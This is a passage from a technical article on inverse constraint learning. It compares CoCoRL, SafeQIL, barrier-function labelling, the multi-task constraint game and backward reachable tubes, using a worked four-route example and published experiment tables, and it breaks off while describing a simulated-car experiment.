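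The driving result shows that the objection depends on the features. Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only the four kinds of dangerous event, leaving out the direction of travel. Driving straight can produce the same amount of speeding and tailgating as turning left, so it can lie inside the hull even though no expert demonstrated it.

The same can happen on the four routes. Suppose the cost depends only on how many metres of rough ground an agent crosses, and the limit is 60. Routes A, B, C and D have 80, 50, 30 and 70 metres. If another expert on a different errand crosses 20 metres, the hull runs from 20 to 50, which includes C and excludes A and D. But if D instead had only 40 metres of rough ground and were forbidden because of ice, the hull would include D and the guarantee would fail. Using fewer features lets the learner do more new things, but the guarantee then depends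 on those features capturing every danger.

In CoCoRL's defense, every policy it permits is safe, and the hull grows as the experts do new things. Without further assumptions, any larger set would include policies that might be unsafe. Kim and colleagues can permit more policies because they further assume that the rewards are known and that the true constraint belongs to a given class. But if the experts' tasks never give them a reason to try C, the hull will never include it, and the loss of three points will be permanent.

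### Labelling the edge of the data as unsafe

Researchers in control theory have also treated whatever lies outside the demonstrations as unsafe, but for individual states. They often use a control barrier function, which assigns each state a number that is zero or higher in a region where a suitable controller can keep the system indefinitely. A safety filter checks each planned control and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest one that keeps the system in that region. Training a neural network as a barrier function requires examples of both safe and unsafe states, but safe demonstrations supply only the safe ones.

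*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes several ways to create the missing labels. Robey and colleagues first sampled states just outside the demonstrated region and labelled them unsafe. In a later method, ROCBF, they labelled the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe. Castañeda and colleagues trained a network to imitate the expert, simulated actions to which the network gave low probability, and labelled the resulting states unsafe.

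Yang and Sibai propose inferring the labels by inverse constraint learning instead. They compared ROCBF with a barrier function trained on the true labels. The table gives the percentage of runs that entered an unsafe state and the percentage that reached the goal.

| Test | ROCBF: unsafe | ROCBF: reached goal | True labels: unsafe | True labels: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding a round obstacle | 0 | 9.8 | 0 | 86.2 |
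| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 | 95.0 | 0.6 | 99.4 |
| Car at constant speed | 69.3 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 98.0 |

The robot never hit the obstacle but rarely reached its goal, because ROCBF had marked as unsafe part of the region the expert visited. On the pendulum, the algorithm misidentified states near the goal as the edge of the data. Castañeda and colleagues' method had a related problem. Where demonstrations were dense, the states it labelled unsafe lay among the expert's safe ones. The method led to collisions in 65.7 percent of quadrotor runs.

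Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe is therefore not enough to make an agent safe. The car and the quadrotor crashed in most runs even though ROCBF had labelled the edge of the data unsafe. The network has to extrapolate beyond this thin band of labels, and the filter works only if some available control keeps the system inside the region. CoCoRL's proof covers every policy in its hull, but there is no similar proof for the states inside an edge drawn around the data.

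### SafeQIL: giving unfamiliar states a low value

In 2026, Papadopoulos and Vouros presented a more flexible approach, Safe Q Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (SafeQIL). It lowers the value of unfamiliar states, so the agent enters them only if the reward is high enough. The method requires observable rewards and doesn't infer a constraint.

A network called a discriminator estimates the probability $d(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations and not from the learner's own attempts. The learner then replaces the task reward $r(s,a)$ with

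$$R(s,a) = d(s)\, r(s,a) + \big(1 - d(s)\big) \ln d(s) .$$

The agent receives most of the normal reward in familiar states but mainly a penalty in unfamiliar ones. The algorithm learns Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a state. For each unfamiliar state, it also finds a similar demonstrated state and penalises any Q-value in the unfamiliar state that is higher than the value of the expert's action in the demonstrated one. An agent that has left the familiar states can still learn to return, because actions that lead back to them earn normal rewards.

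In the new task on the four routes, we can treat each route as a single state and B, worth 9 points, as the demonstrated state closest to C and D. If $d$ is 0.1 for C and D, each has a value of $0.1 \times 12 + 0.9 \ln 0.1$, or −0.87, so the agent prefers B. If $d$ is above about 0.76, it prefers C and D. The cap on Q-values doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm balances the cap against the other terms. At $d = 0.9$, the cap lowers the value of C and D only from 10.8 to 10.6. If C and D were worth 120 points, a $d$ of 0.09 would be almost enough to make the agent leave B. SafeQIL can therefore permit something new, unlike CoCoRL with each route as a separate feature. But $d$ measures how familiar a route is, not how dangerous it is, so the agent cannot tell which of C and D is safe if they look equally unfamiliar.

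Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated robot tasks, with 40 demonstrations per task that a person recorded using a keyboard. They compared it with the neural-network ICRL method that Malik, Anwar and colleagues published in 2021, the variational method of Liu and colleagues, and an imitation method that rewards the agent for resembling the expert. Each table entry below gives the average reward, then the average safety cost, over three training runs. For ICRL, the table shows whichever of two configurations had the lower cost.

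| Task | SafeQIL | ICRL | Variational ICRL | Imitation | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 5.3 / 34.2 | −0.5 / 42.8 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within a boundary | 27.1 / 29.3 | 8.2 / 34.1 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8 / 70.1 | −15.8 / 145.9 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 14.1 / 0 |
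| Push an object | −0.6 / 57.2 | 1.2 / 178.8 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than ICRL and imitation on every task, and the lowest cost of any method on the obstacle task. On the circling task, the variational method had less than a fifth of SafeQIL's cost and nearly the same reward. On the button task, it had half the cost but a much lower reward. Imitation earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. SafeQIL's reward was negative on the button and pushing tasks, and its cost on the button task varied greatly between runs (standard deviation 73.0). The human demonstrator had no violations on any task and earned more reward than SafeQIL on all but the circling task.

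Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned SafeQIL and its competitors separately for each task to improve the balance between reward and cost. A user who doesn't know the true cost could not do this. In their tests on the obstacle task, removing SafeQIL's penalty for unfamiliar states raised the average cost from 34.2 to 45.0. Removing the cap on Q-values lowered the average cost to 29.0 but made it vary more between runs, so the cap's contribution to safety is unclear.

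More demonstrations did not reliably make SafeQIL safer. On the obstacle task, its cost was 34.2 with 40 demonstrations, 34.1 with 160 and 43.9 with 320. On the pushing task, it rose from 57.2 with 40 demonstrations to 100.1 with 160, then fell to 77.3 with 320. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's habits changed over several days of recording, so the data contained different actions for nearly identical states. Such variety is useful to CoCoRL because each new safe policy either enlarges the hull or leaves it unchanged.

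## Learning one constraint from many tasks: the maze experiment of Kim and colleagues

CoCoRL combines recordings of several experts without knowing their rewards. Also in 2023, Kim and colleagues studied a learner that knows each expert's reward. They noted that it is "not clear how to break ties" between constraints that differ only on unvisited states, so they aimed for a policy that behaves safely rather than for the true constraint. They also recorded experts on several tasks under the same constraint, because a route that is unattractive in one task may be attractive in another.

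### A game between a policy and a constraint

The method is a game with two players, both of them parts of the learner. The policy player finds the policy with the highest reward under the current constraint. The constraint player then finds the constraint that best separates the learner from the expert, meaning that the learner's policies would cost a lot under it and the expert's would cost little. After round $i$ it chooses

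$$c_{i+1} = \arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{j=1}^{i} \big( J_c(\pi_j) - J_c(\pi_E) \big) - R(c) .$$

Here $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over an episode of $T$ steps, $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of constraints the learner considers, and $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_i$ are the learner's policies so far. The regulariser $R(c)$ biases the choice towards a default and prevents large changes between rounds. The policy player may incur as much cost as the expert under the current constraint, so the learner only has to be as safe as the expert.

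On the four routes, the game starts with no costs and the policy player takes A. The constraint player separates A from B by putting a cost on A. The policy player then takes B, as the expert does, and the game ends. C and D never enter the comparison, so their costs depend entirely on the regulariser $R(c)$. The learner ends with {A} if the regulariser favours low costs and {A, C, D} if it favours high ones. Kim and colleagues allow any strongly convex function as the regulariser.

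They proved a guarantee for the policy, their Theorem 3.1. Suppose that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true constraint $c^*$. Then in at least one round, the best policy $\pi$ under that round's constraint satisfies

$$J_{c^*}(\pi) - J_{c^*}(\pi_E) \le \bar\epsilon\, T \quad \text{and} \quad J_r(\pi) \ge J_r(\pi_E) ,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward. The quantity $\bar\epsilon$ is the constraint player's average regret, which is how much better it would have done per round by choosing the single best constraint in hindsight every time. Standard algorithms make it shrink towards zero as the rounds go on.

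The reward bound holds because the expert's policy always fits within the budget, so the learner can never do worse than copy it. For the safety bound, suppose the learner's policies broke the true constraint much more than the expert does, on average over the rounds. The true constraint would separate learner from expert well, and a constraint player with low regret would have found a constraint that separates them at least as well. But each policy satisfies the constraint it was trained under, which limits how large the separation can be. The theorem doesn't identify the good round. Since both bounds hold on average, a learner could also pick one of its policies at random for each episode.

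The proof doesn't require an optimal expert, and it covers only the reward $r$. In the four-route example, all four remaining candidates lead to B in the original task, so they satisfy both bounds regardless of which route they would permit once C and D become worth 12 points.

### Why a single task forbids too much

In practice the policy player usually receives a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation, which helps it explore. Kim and colleagues warn that this bonus also lets the constraint player gain by forbidding every state the expert never visited.

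Even a tiny gain can decide the outcome. Once A is forbidden, a learner that follows the maximum entropy model with $\beta = 1$ takes C and D on 1.8 percent of trips each. The expert takes neither, so putting a cost of 1 on either route makes the learner's expected cost 0.018 higher than the expert's. The constraint player's objective sums over all earlier policies, so this difference accumulates until it outweighs the regulariser. The learner then forbids both C and D, and loses the 12 points that C would have safely earned in the later task.

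### What a second task adds

The multi-task version has one policy player per task and a single constraint player. For $K$ tasks with rewards $r^1, \dots, r^K$ and experts $\pi_E^1, \dots, \pi_E^K$, the players solve

$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{F}} \; \min_{\pi^1, \dots, \pi^K} \; \max_{\lambda^1, \dots, \lambda^K > 0} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ J_{r^k - \lambda^k c}(\pi_E^k) - J_{r^k - \lambda^k c}(\pi^k) \Big] .$$

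Each task has its own multiplier $\lambda^k$, which converts cost into lost reward and rises until that task's policy satisfies the constraint. Before the game starts, the learner discards every constraint that any expert would violate. It then alternates as before, but the constraint player compares all the learner's policies with all the experts at once.

An extra task can break a tie between candidates by showing that a route the expert uses is permitted, or that a more rewarding route the expert passes up is forbidden. Suppose that the expert takes the best permitted route, and that in a second task A and B keep their rewards of 10 and 9 while C and D get new ones. The second task then narrows the four candidates left by the first as follows.

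| Reward of C and D in the second task | The expert takes | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | B | {A}, {A, C}, {A, D}, {A, C, D} |
| 5 and 13 | B | {A, D}, {A, C, D} |
| 12 and 12 | C | {A}, {A, D} |
| 12 and 13 | C | {A, D} |

When C is worth 12 and D is worth 13, the expert's choice of C shows that C is safe and D is not, which leaves only the true constraint. The game finds it in one round. With no constraint, the policy players take A in the first task and D in the second, while the experts take B and C. The constraint that best separates them therefore has a cost of 1 on A and D and 0 on the others. If C and D were worth the same, the expert would have no reason to prefer D, so its choice of C would not show that D is unsafe.

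The second task also helps when the expert is imperfect. Under the maximum entropy model with $\beta = 1$, each trip in the second task that avoids D multiplies the odds that D is forbidden by 3.6. Starting from even odds between {A} and {A, D}, three such trips are enough for 95 percent confidence, compared with about 165 in the original task.

The tasks need to differ in their rewards, not just in their starts and goals. On the 5 × 5 grid of Chou, Berenson and Ozay, the expert always wanted the shortest path, so new starts and goals could not show whether the last two cells were safe. A task that rewarded the expert for visiting the centre would show whether that cell was safe, since an expert who could enter safely through the opening would do so.

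### Can enough experts identify the constraint?

Kim and colleagues also asked when the experts determine the true constraint uniquely. They treat the cost $c^*$ as a vector with $|S||A|$ entries, one for each state-action pair, and each occupancy measure as a point in the same space. The occupancy measures of policies with an expected cost of exactly zero lie on a hyperplane perpendicular to $c^*$. With enough experts on that hyperplane, the learner could work out the hyperplane's orientation and hence $c^*$.

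Their Lemma 3.2 assumes $|S||A|$ distinct optimal experts, none of whose occupancy measures is a mixture of the others'. It also assumes that each of these measures lies in the relative interior of the set of all occupancy measures, not on its edge. Under these assumptions, $c^*$ is the only non-zero vector, up to scaling, that is orthogonal to every difference between the experts' occupancy measures. Kim and colleagues call the assumptions quite strong. A 10 × 10 grid with four moves per cell would need 400 experts.

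The assumptions are stronger than the number of experts suggests. An occupancy measure lies on the edge of the set if it is zero for some pair that another policy could visit, so an expert in the relative interior must visit every reachable pair. On the four routes, every expert would have to take A and D some of the time, which no safe expert does. The lemma therefore cannot apply to a hard constraint that forbids a reachable state, the case in which the ties arise. It could apply only if costs can be negative, as Kim and colleagues allow, so that good behaviour in one place can offset bad behaviour in another.

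Even then, few tasks would produce the required experts. Total reward is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so the best point on the hyperplane normally lies where the hyperplane meets the edge of the set. It can lie in the interior only if every policy on the hyperplane earns the same reward. This requires each policy's reward to equal a constant plus a fixed multiple of its cost. The tasks would then differ only in scale, and since the learner knows the rewards, it could infer the constraint from a single expert of this kind.

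The claim of uniqueness also needs correcting, because a cost of 1 everywhere is orthogonal to every difference between two occupancy measures, just as $c^*$ is. The entries of every occupancy measure have the same total, so the entries of any such difference sum to zero. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim (a different Kim), Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use the same fact about rewards, that adding a constant to all of them does not change which policies are best.

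Konwoo Kim and colleagues illustrate their lemma with $|S||A| = 2$. With one state and two actions, each occupancy measure has the form $(p, 1-p)$. The difference between any two is a multiple of $(1, -1)$, and the only vectors perpendicular to it are multiples of $(1, 1)$. The calculation would therefore assign both actions the same cost, whatever the true constraint is.

With several states, an added constant is not the only ambiguity. Take any function $v$ of the state and add

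$$h(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[ v(s') \mid s, a \big]$$

to the cost, where $s'$ is the next state. Over a discounted trajectory, the amount subtracted at each step cancels the amount added at the next, which leaves only $v$ at the starting state. The total cost of every policy changes by the same amount, so no set of experts in this environment can rule the addition out. The most that the experts can determine is the constraint up to scaling and additions of this form. These are harmless while the environment stays the same, provided that the learner fixes the constant by requiring the experts' total cost to be zero.

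If the transition probabilities change, the terms no longer cancel. IRL has the same difficulty with rewards, and experts in different environments can help. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition on the environments under which their experts together determine the reward up to a constant. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that if the experts are only approximately optimal, the learned reward can perform very poorly in a new environment even when the condition holds. The constraint game also depends on the environment in another way, because the constraint it recovers may include states that are not failures themselves but lead to failure. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) examines this dependence.

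### A guarantee on average over tasks

Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery of the constraint too strong a goal, calling it a "red herring on realistic problems" in their discussion of Chou and colleagues. A learner that will never have a reason to visit a state does not need to know whether that state is forbidden. They therefore proved a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from one fixed distribution.

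In Theorem 3.5, the experts are safe on average, the class $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true constraint, and every constraint in $\mathcal{F}$ permits at least one policy. With enough training tasks, at least one round then produces a constraint for which, with high probability,

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[ J_{c^*}(\pi^\tau) - J_{c^*}(\pi_E^\tau) \big] \le \bar\epsilon\, T + 3\epsilon T \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[ J_{r^\tau}(\pi^\tau) - J_{r^\tau}(\pi_E^\tau) \big] \ge -2\epsilon T .$$

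The average is over new tasks $\tau$ from the same distribution, $\pi^\tau$ is the learner's policy for a task, and $\epsilon$ is the error from having seen only some of the tasks. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with $1/\epsilon^2$.

The proof shows that a sample of tasks is representative, meaning that a constraint separates learner from expert to nearly the same degree in new tasks as in the training tasks. If the choice between tied constraints never mattered in a large sample of tasks, it will rarely matter in a new one.

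The formula is little help in deciding how many tasks to record. With four routes there are 16 possible sets of forbidden routes, so with one choice per trip, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 95 percent confidence, the bound in their proof requires about 1,300 tasks, although two well-chosen tasks were enough to find the constraint exactly. Even with 1,300 tasks, the bound guarantees only that the learner's average violation rate exceeds the experts' by at most 30 percentage points plus the regret.

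The average can also hide a serious failure. Suppose that one task in a thousand makes D the best route. A learner that permits D breaks the constraint in only 0.1 percent of tasks, which is well within the guarantee, but it does so every time that task comes up. If an engineer gives the agent a new kind of task, the distribution of tasks changes and the guarantee no longer applies. Kim and colleagues' argument against exact recovery is reasonable for a robot that will repeat the kinds of task it learned from, but much weaker for a constraint that people want to reuse in situations they haven't foreseen.

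### One unknown number: the ant tests

The first experiments used a single task. A simulated four-legged ant earned reward for moving in the positive $x$ direction. One version limited its speed to 0.75, and the other required it to stay on one side of the line $y = 0.5x$. The learner had 20 demonstrations. It knew the form of each constraint, so it had to find only the speed limit or the slope.

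Kim and colleagues compared the first and tenth rounds of the game with their own adaptation of Chou and colleagues' method. The table shows averages over three runs. Reward and true cost are relative to the expert's, so a negative cost means the learner was safer than the expert.

| Test and method | Error in the learned constraint | Reward relative to expert | True cost relative to expert |
|---|---|---|---|
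| Speed, round 1 | 0.249 | −12.3 | +244.3 |
| Speed, round 10 | 0.006 | +46.8 | +21.6 |
| Speed, adaptation of Chou and colleagues | 0.246 | +28.3 | +134.6 |
| Position, round 1 | 0.052 | −569.3 | −270.1 |
| Position, round 10 | 0.000 | +72.1 | −133.6 |
| Position, adaptation of Chou and colleagues | 0.311 | −384.8 | +1,958.4 |

By the tenth round of the game, both learned constraints were almost exactly right. The comparison mainly shows the value of repeating the process, rather than a weakness in the 2018 method. Sampling whole trajectories was impractical for episodes of more than 1,000 steps, so Kim and colleagues searched among policies instead. They also replaced the integer program with the regression from their own method, and ran it only once. On the speed test, this single pass had nearly the same error as the first round of the game.

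In these tests, the reward pushes the ant directly against the limit, as it pushes an agent towards route A. The known form of the constraint determines whatever the expert's behaviour does not reveal, so the tests do not involve a difficult tie between constraints.

Kim and colleagues repeated the tests with random noise added to the expert's actions. The learner no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but it earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe. This agrees with the theorem, which guarantees a policy at least as good as the expert's but not recovery of the constraint. Because the guarantee is only relative to the expert, a learner may repeat the expert's violations.

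### Ten goals in a maze

In the multi-task experiment, Kim and colleagues placed the ant in a maze, which they divided into a 10 × 10 grid for planning. The ant could walk through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1. In each of the ten tasks, the ant started at the top left or bottom left and had to reach a different cell in the right-hand column. Its reward was higher the closer it was to the goal, which made walking straight through a wall attractive.

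Kim and colleagues represented the constraint with a neural network. In each round, they trained it to output a high value for states the learner visited and a low value for states the experts visited. To draw a map, they averaged its output over 100,000 points in each cell and counted the cell as a wall if the average exceeded 0.5.

The map below shows what the network learned from one task. A # marks a true wall, which the network found. An x marks a safe cell that it wrongly treated as a wall, and a dot marks a safe cell that it permitted.

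```
.  .  #  #  #  x  x  x  x  x
.  .  #  #  #  x  x  .  .  .
.  .  #  #  #  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  #  #  #  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  #  #  #  .  #  #  #  x
.  .  #  #  #  .  #  #  #  x
.  .  .  .  .  .  #  #  #  x
.  .  .  .  x  x  #  #  #  x
.  .  .  .  .  .  #  #  #  x
.  .  .  .  .  .  #  #  #  x
```

The network marked all 36 wall cells as forbidden, but it also marked 15 cells that are not walls. Seven of the ten goals lie in forbidden cells, so an agent that obeyed this constraint would never enter a wall but would fail to reach those goals.

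Kim and colleagues also trained a separate network on each of the ten tasks, then combined the networks' outputs in each cell by taking either the average or the maximum. The comparison below comes from counting cells in their printed maps.

| Source of the constraint | Safe cells wrongly forbidden, of 64 | Goals in forbidden cells, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 7 |
| Average of ten single-task networks | 16 | 6 |
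| Maximum of ten single-task networks | 33 | 10 |
| One network trained on all ten tasks | 0 | 0 |

None of the four missed a true wall. The average did no better than a single task, and the layout of the maze suggests why. An agent can reach the lower part of the right-hand column only from above, so one task requires the bottom cell, two require the next cell up, and so on. The averaged constraint forbids the bottom four cells, each required by at most four of the ten tasks, and permits the two cells above them, which five and six tasks require. Averaging therefore works like a majority vote, and can forbid a cell that a few tasks require because many others give no reason to enter it.

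Taking the maximum is even worse, because one network's mistake is enough to forbid a cell. The comparison does not include the minimum, which would forbid a cell only if all ten networks did. This would better reflect the fact that one safe visit is enough to show that a cell is allowed. Training one network on all the tasks has much the same effect, because every expert's visits serve as examples of safe behaviour.

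After one round, the multi-task learner matched the experts' reward and violations across the ten tasks. Kim and colleagues gave it demonstrations for all ten goals, so the experiment does not directly measure performance on a new task. The map is indirect evidence of that performance, because an agent that knows where the walls are can plan a safe path to any goal in the maze.

The maze is a favourable case. Its walls stand between the starting points and the goals, so walking through them is a tempting shortcut in many tasks. A forbidden cell in a corner that no task gave the agent a reason to enter would have resembled route D, and ten tasks would have revealed no more about it than one. The training method may also partly explain the thickness of the learned walls. As in the counting experiment on the smaller grid, when the expert avoids a shortcut through three wall cells, this shows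 only that at least one of them is forbidden. The network learns to give a high cost to all three unless an expert has visited one, which happens to be correct in this maze.

### Which additional experts are informative

What the tasks add matters more than their number, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues made this precise for rewards in 2026. In their setting, all demonstrators imperfectly pursue the same unknown reward, and there is no constraint to infer. The learner knows an upper bound on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and it keeps the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all rewards consistent with these bounds.

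A new demonstrator with occupancy measure $d'$ and bound $\epsilon'$ makes the set strictly smaller if and only if

$$\epsilon' < \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \text{SubOpt}(r, d') ,$$

where $\text{SubOpt}(r, d')$ is the reward that the demonstrator gives up, compared with the best policy, if $r$ is the true reward. In other words, at least one reward still in the set must make the new behaviour look worse than its bound allows. Visiting new places is one way to meet the condition. If earlier demonstrators covered 50 state-action pairs and the new one spends 20 percent of its time elsewhere, a bound below $0.2/50 = 0.004$ is sufficient, with rewards scaled so that they add up to one.

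The same reasoning applies to Konwoo Kim and colleagues' method, although the result itself does not apply directly, since in their method the rewards are known and the constraint is not. A new expert is informative if some remaining candidate constraint either forbids what the expert did or permits something better. A task with C worth 12 and D worth 13 therefore eliminates three of the four candidates, while a repeat of the original task eliminates none.

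Other work on inferring rewards shows a limit to this comparison. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) inferred a separate reward for each of many agents by assuming that their behaviour varies along a few shared dimensions. This lets the method infer an agent's reward even in states that only other agents visit. In a simulated recommender system with 128 agents and 500 decisions each, the inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.78 with the true ones in states the agent itself had never visited, compared with 0.18 when each agent was fitted separately. But the method requires that some agents visit each state, and that the agents together vary enough to reveal all the shared dimensions. Safe experts never visit a forbidden state, so pooling their recordings cannot supply the missing visits. A learner can infer that the state is forbidden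 only if an expert passed up a known reward by avoiding it.

### Where more tasks do not help

Two adaptations of the game from 2025 show how it can fail even with varied data. Yang and Sibai used the game to label states for a control barrier function. They took a known controller that ignores safety and filtered its actions through the current constraint, instead of training a policy in every round. They report that the resulting barrier functions outperformed the two earlier methods and performed nearly as well as one trained on the true labels.

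They also note that the learned constraint can be too strict. If the expert departs from the known controller for some reason other than safety, the filtered controller visits safe states that the expert does not, and the constraint player learns to forbid them. The same would happen on the four routes if C also earned 9 points, the expert took B out of habit, and the policy player happened to choose C. The constraint player would then forbid C. Another task in which an expert takes C would correct the mistake, but no task would correct it if all the experts shared the habit.

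More tasks cannot help either if the class $\mathcal{F}$ does not contain the true constraint. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) studied rules that depend on the order of events, such as avoiding a blue region until the agent has reached a green one. A cost on individual states cannot express this rule. An expert who crosses the blue region after reaching the green one seems to show that blue is always safe, so each such demonstration pushes the learner towards a constraint that is too permissive.

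Cho and colleagues kept the two-player game but let the constraint player search for formulas in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "until". They tested the learned rules in new environments on four navigation and manipulation tasks. The five comparison methods, including the multi-task game, broke the true rule in more than 85.9 percent of trajectories, with one exception. On one task, one of these methods had a lower rate, but it often got stuck at the start. The temporal-logic version had the lowest violation rate on every task, although it still broke the rule in 63.3 percent of trajectories when a robot had to insert a peg into holes at unfamiliar angles. Most of those violations were slight, and Cho and colleagues attribute them partly to the reinforcement learning step, which treats the learned rule as a soft constraint and sometimes breaks it to gain reward.

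## States of failure and states from which failure is unavoidable: Qadri and colleagues

Another task can distinguish two candidate constraints if its reward makes the expert act differently under each. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), Mohamad Qadri, Gokul Swamy and colleagues proved that for some pairs of constraints, no reward does this. For example, one constraint might forbid a car from hitting a tree, while another also forbids every state from which the car can no longer avoid hitting it. A safe driver behaves the same way under both, whatever the destination.

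### The failure set and the tube around it

The failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states in which failure has already happened, such as those in which the car is touching the tree. The backward reachable tube of $\mathcal{F}$ contains every state from which failure is unavoidable in the worst case:

$$\text{BRT}(\mathcal{F}) = \{\, s : \text{against every control policy, some disturbance drives the system from } s \text{ into } \mathcal{F} \,\} .$$

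A disturbance is an outside influence such as wind or a loss of grip. The tube includes the failure set itself.

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a tree and can only brake. Its state is its distance $x$ from the tree and its speed $v$. With a maximum deceleration of $a$, the car needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop, so the tube contains every state in which $x$ is smaller than that. If $a$ is 5 m/s² and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the tube extends 40 metres from the tree, so a car 30 metres away has not crashed yet but certainly will. At 10 m/s the tube extends only 10 metres, so a car 30 metres away could still stop.

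Control engineers compute tubes with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. They start from a margin $h(s)$, which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. They then compute a value $V(s)$, the smallest margin the system will ever have if it is controlled as well as possible against the worst disturbance. The tube consists of the states where $V$ is negative. If the margin is the distance to the tree, the braking car has $V = x - v^2/(2a)$. At 20 m/s, $V$ is 10 metres for a car that starts 50 metres away and −10 metres for one that starts 30 metres away. The computation requires the failure set, which a learner with only demonstrations lacks.

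### Why safe behaviour cannot separate them

Lemma 4.1 shows that two experts with the same objective have the same optimal policies when one must avoid the failure set and the other must avoid the whole tube. A policy that never reaches the failure set never enters the tube, because failure is unavoidable from there. The converse holds because the tube contains the failure set. Both constraints therefore permit the same policies, so the best policies are the same for any objective.

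The argument also applies to every set between the failure set and the tube. For example, a constraint could forbid both hitting the tree and being within 25 metres of it at 20 m/s. The maximum entropy model cannot rank these candidates either, because they permit the same trajectories and therefore have the same partition function and likelihood. This holds provided that each trajectory runs long enough for a car in the tube to reach the tree.

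Suppose that route D passes through a gate and then over a collapsed bridge, with no room to turn round in between. If a second task makes D the most rewarding route and the expert still avoids it, the learner can infer that something on D is forbidden, but not whether it is the gate, the bridge or both. Unlike with the earlier ties, changing the rewards again would not help. The answer matters only for an agent that can turn round there, for instance if it is sent to fetch an object from just behind the gate.

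The lemma requires an expert who avoids failure under every possible disturbance. Suppose the road's grip varies, so that the car can brake at anything from 4 to 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the edge of the tube is then 50 metres from the tree, which is the stopping distance in the worst case. A driver who starts braking at 45 metres on a dry day enters the tube and still stops in time. This demonstration separates the two candidates because it shows that one of the tube's states is not itself a failure. A recording that ends too early can also separate them, for example if it stops when a car crosses a finishing line at full speed just before the tree.

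### A learner that recovers the tube

Since the demonstrations fit both candidates, the learning algorithm determines which one the learner returns. Theorem 4.2 concerns an idealised first round of the constraint game that Konwoo Kim and colleagues introduced, with a single task:

1. The learner starts without a constraint and finds the policy that maximises reward plus causal entropy. Because of the entropy term, this policy visits every state at least occasionally.
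2. A classifier learns to tell the learner's states from the expert's. With unlimited data, its best score for a state is
$$\hat{c}_1(s) = \ln \frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)} ,$$
where $\rho_0(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are how often the learner and the expert visit the state.
3. Where the expert never goes, the denominator is zero and the score is infinite. The learner forbids exactly these states.

The theorem assumes that the expert also maximises reward plus entropy, subject to the true constraint. Such an expert never enters the tube, and the proof assumes that it visits every state outside the tube. The learner therefore forbids only the tube.

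This constraint forbids everything outside the expert's support, which makes it the most restrictive candidate, and the theorem gives conditions under which it is correct. Qadri and colleagues call their assumptions fairly mild, but the coverage assumption is demanding. On the four routes, the classifier would return {A, C, D} from the ten demonstrations, and if the expert is a perfect optimiser, it would return the same set even with unlimited data.

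Every safe state must also be reachable by a safe path, a condition the proof leaves out. A clearing surrounded by trees may be safe, but no safe driver can get into it. The unconstrained learner gets there by driving through the trees, so the classifier forbids the clearing.

Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, and suggest combining demonstrations from many tasks. They replace $\rho_E$ with the sum of all the experts' visits and conclude that the result carries over. They show that the learner forbids every state in the tube, but the learned set equals the tube only if the experts together visit every safe state. Otherwise the set also includes the safe states that no expert visited, and is over-restrictive.

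A learner that favours small constraints might break the tie by forbidding only contact with the tree. Suppose the greedy method of Scobee and Sastry can choose "contact with the tree" as one piece. Every trajectory that enters the tube ends in contact with the tree, so no piece within the tube rules out more probability. Once the learner has forbidden contact, adding the rest of the tube does not improve the fit, so the learner leaves it out. The theorem therefore applies to learners that forbid as much as the data allow, not to every method of learning constraints.

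### Two simulated cars and a round obstacle

The experiments used a simulated car whose state was its position and heading. The car moved forward at 0.6 units per second unless its controls changed that, and a disturbance could push it at up to 0.6 in each of two perpendicular directions. The agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at up to 1.5 radians per second. For the less agile version, both limits were 0.7. The true constraint was a round obstacle with a radius of 1.

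We can see from these numbers why the two tubes differ. The agile car, when facing the obstacle, can reverse at 0.9 units per second, slightly faster than the strongest possible push of 0.85. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so a push towards the obstacle can overpower it if it has no time to turn away.

Qadri and colleagues trained experts that were given the obstacle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations for each car, with varied starts and goals. They ran the multi-task constraint game on these demonstrations, using a neural network to represent the constraint. The network's output ranged from −1 to 1, and they treated states with an output above 0.6 as forbidden. Separately, they computed the true tube for each car on a grid of eight million states.

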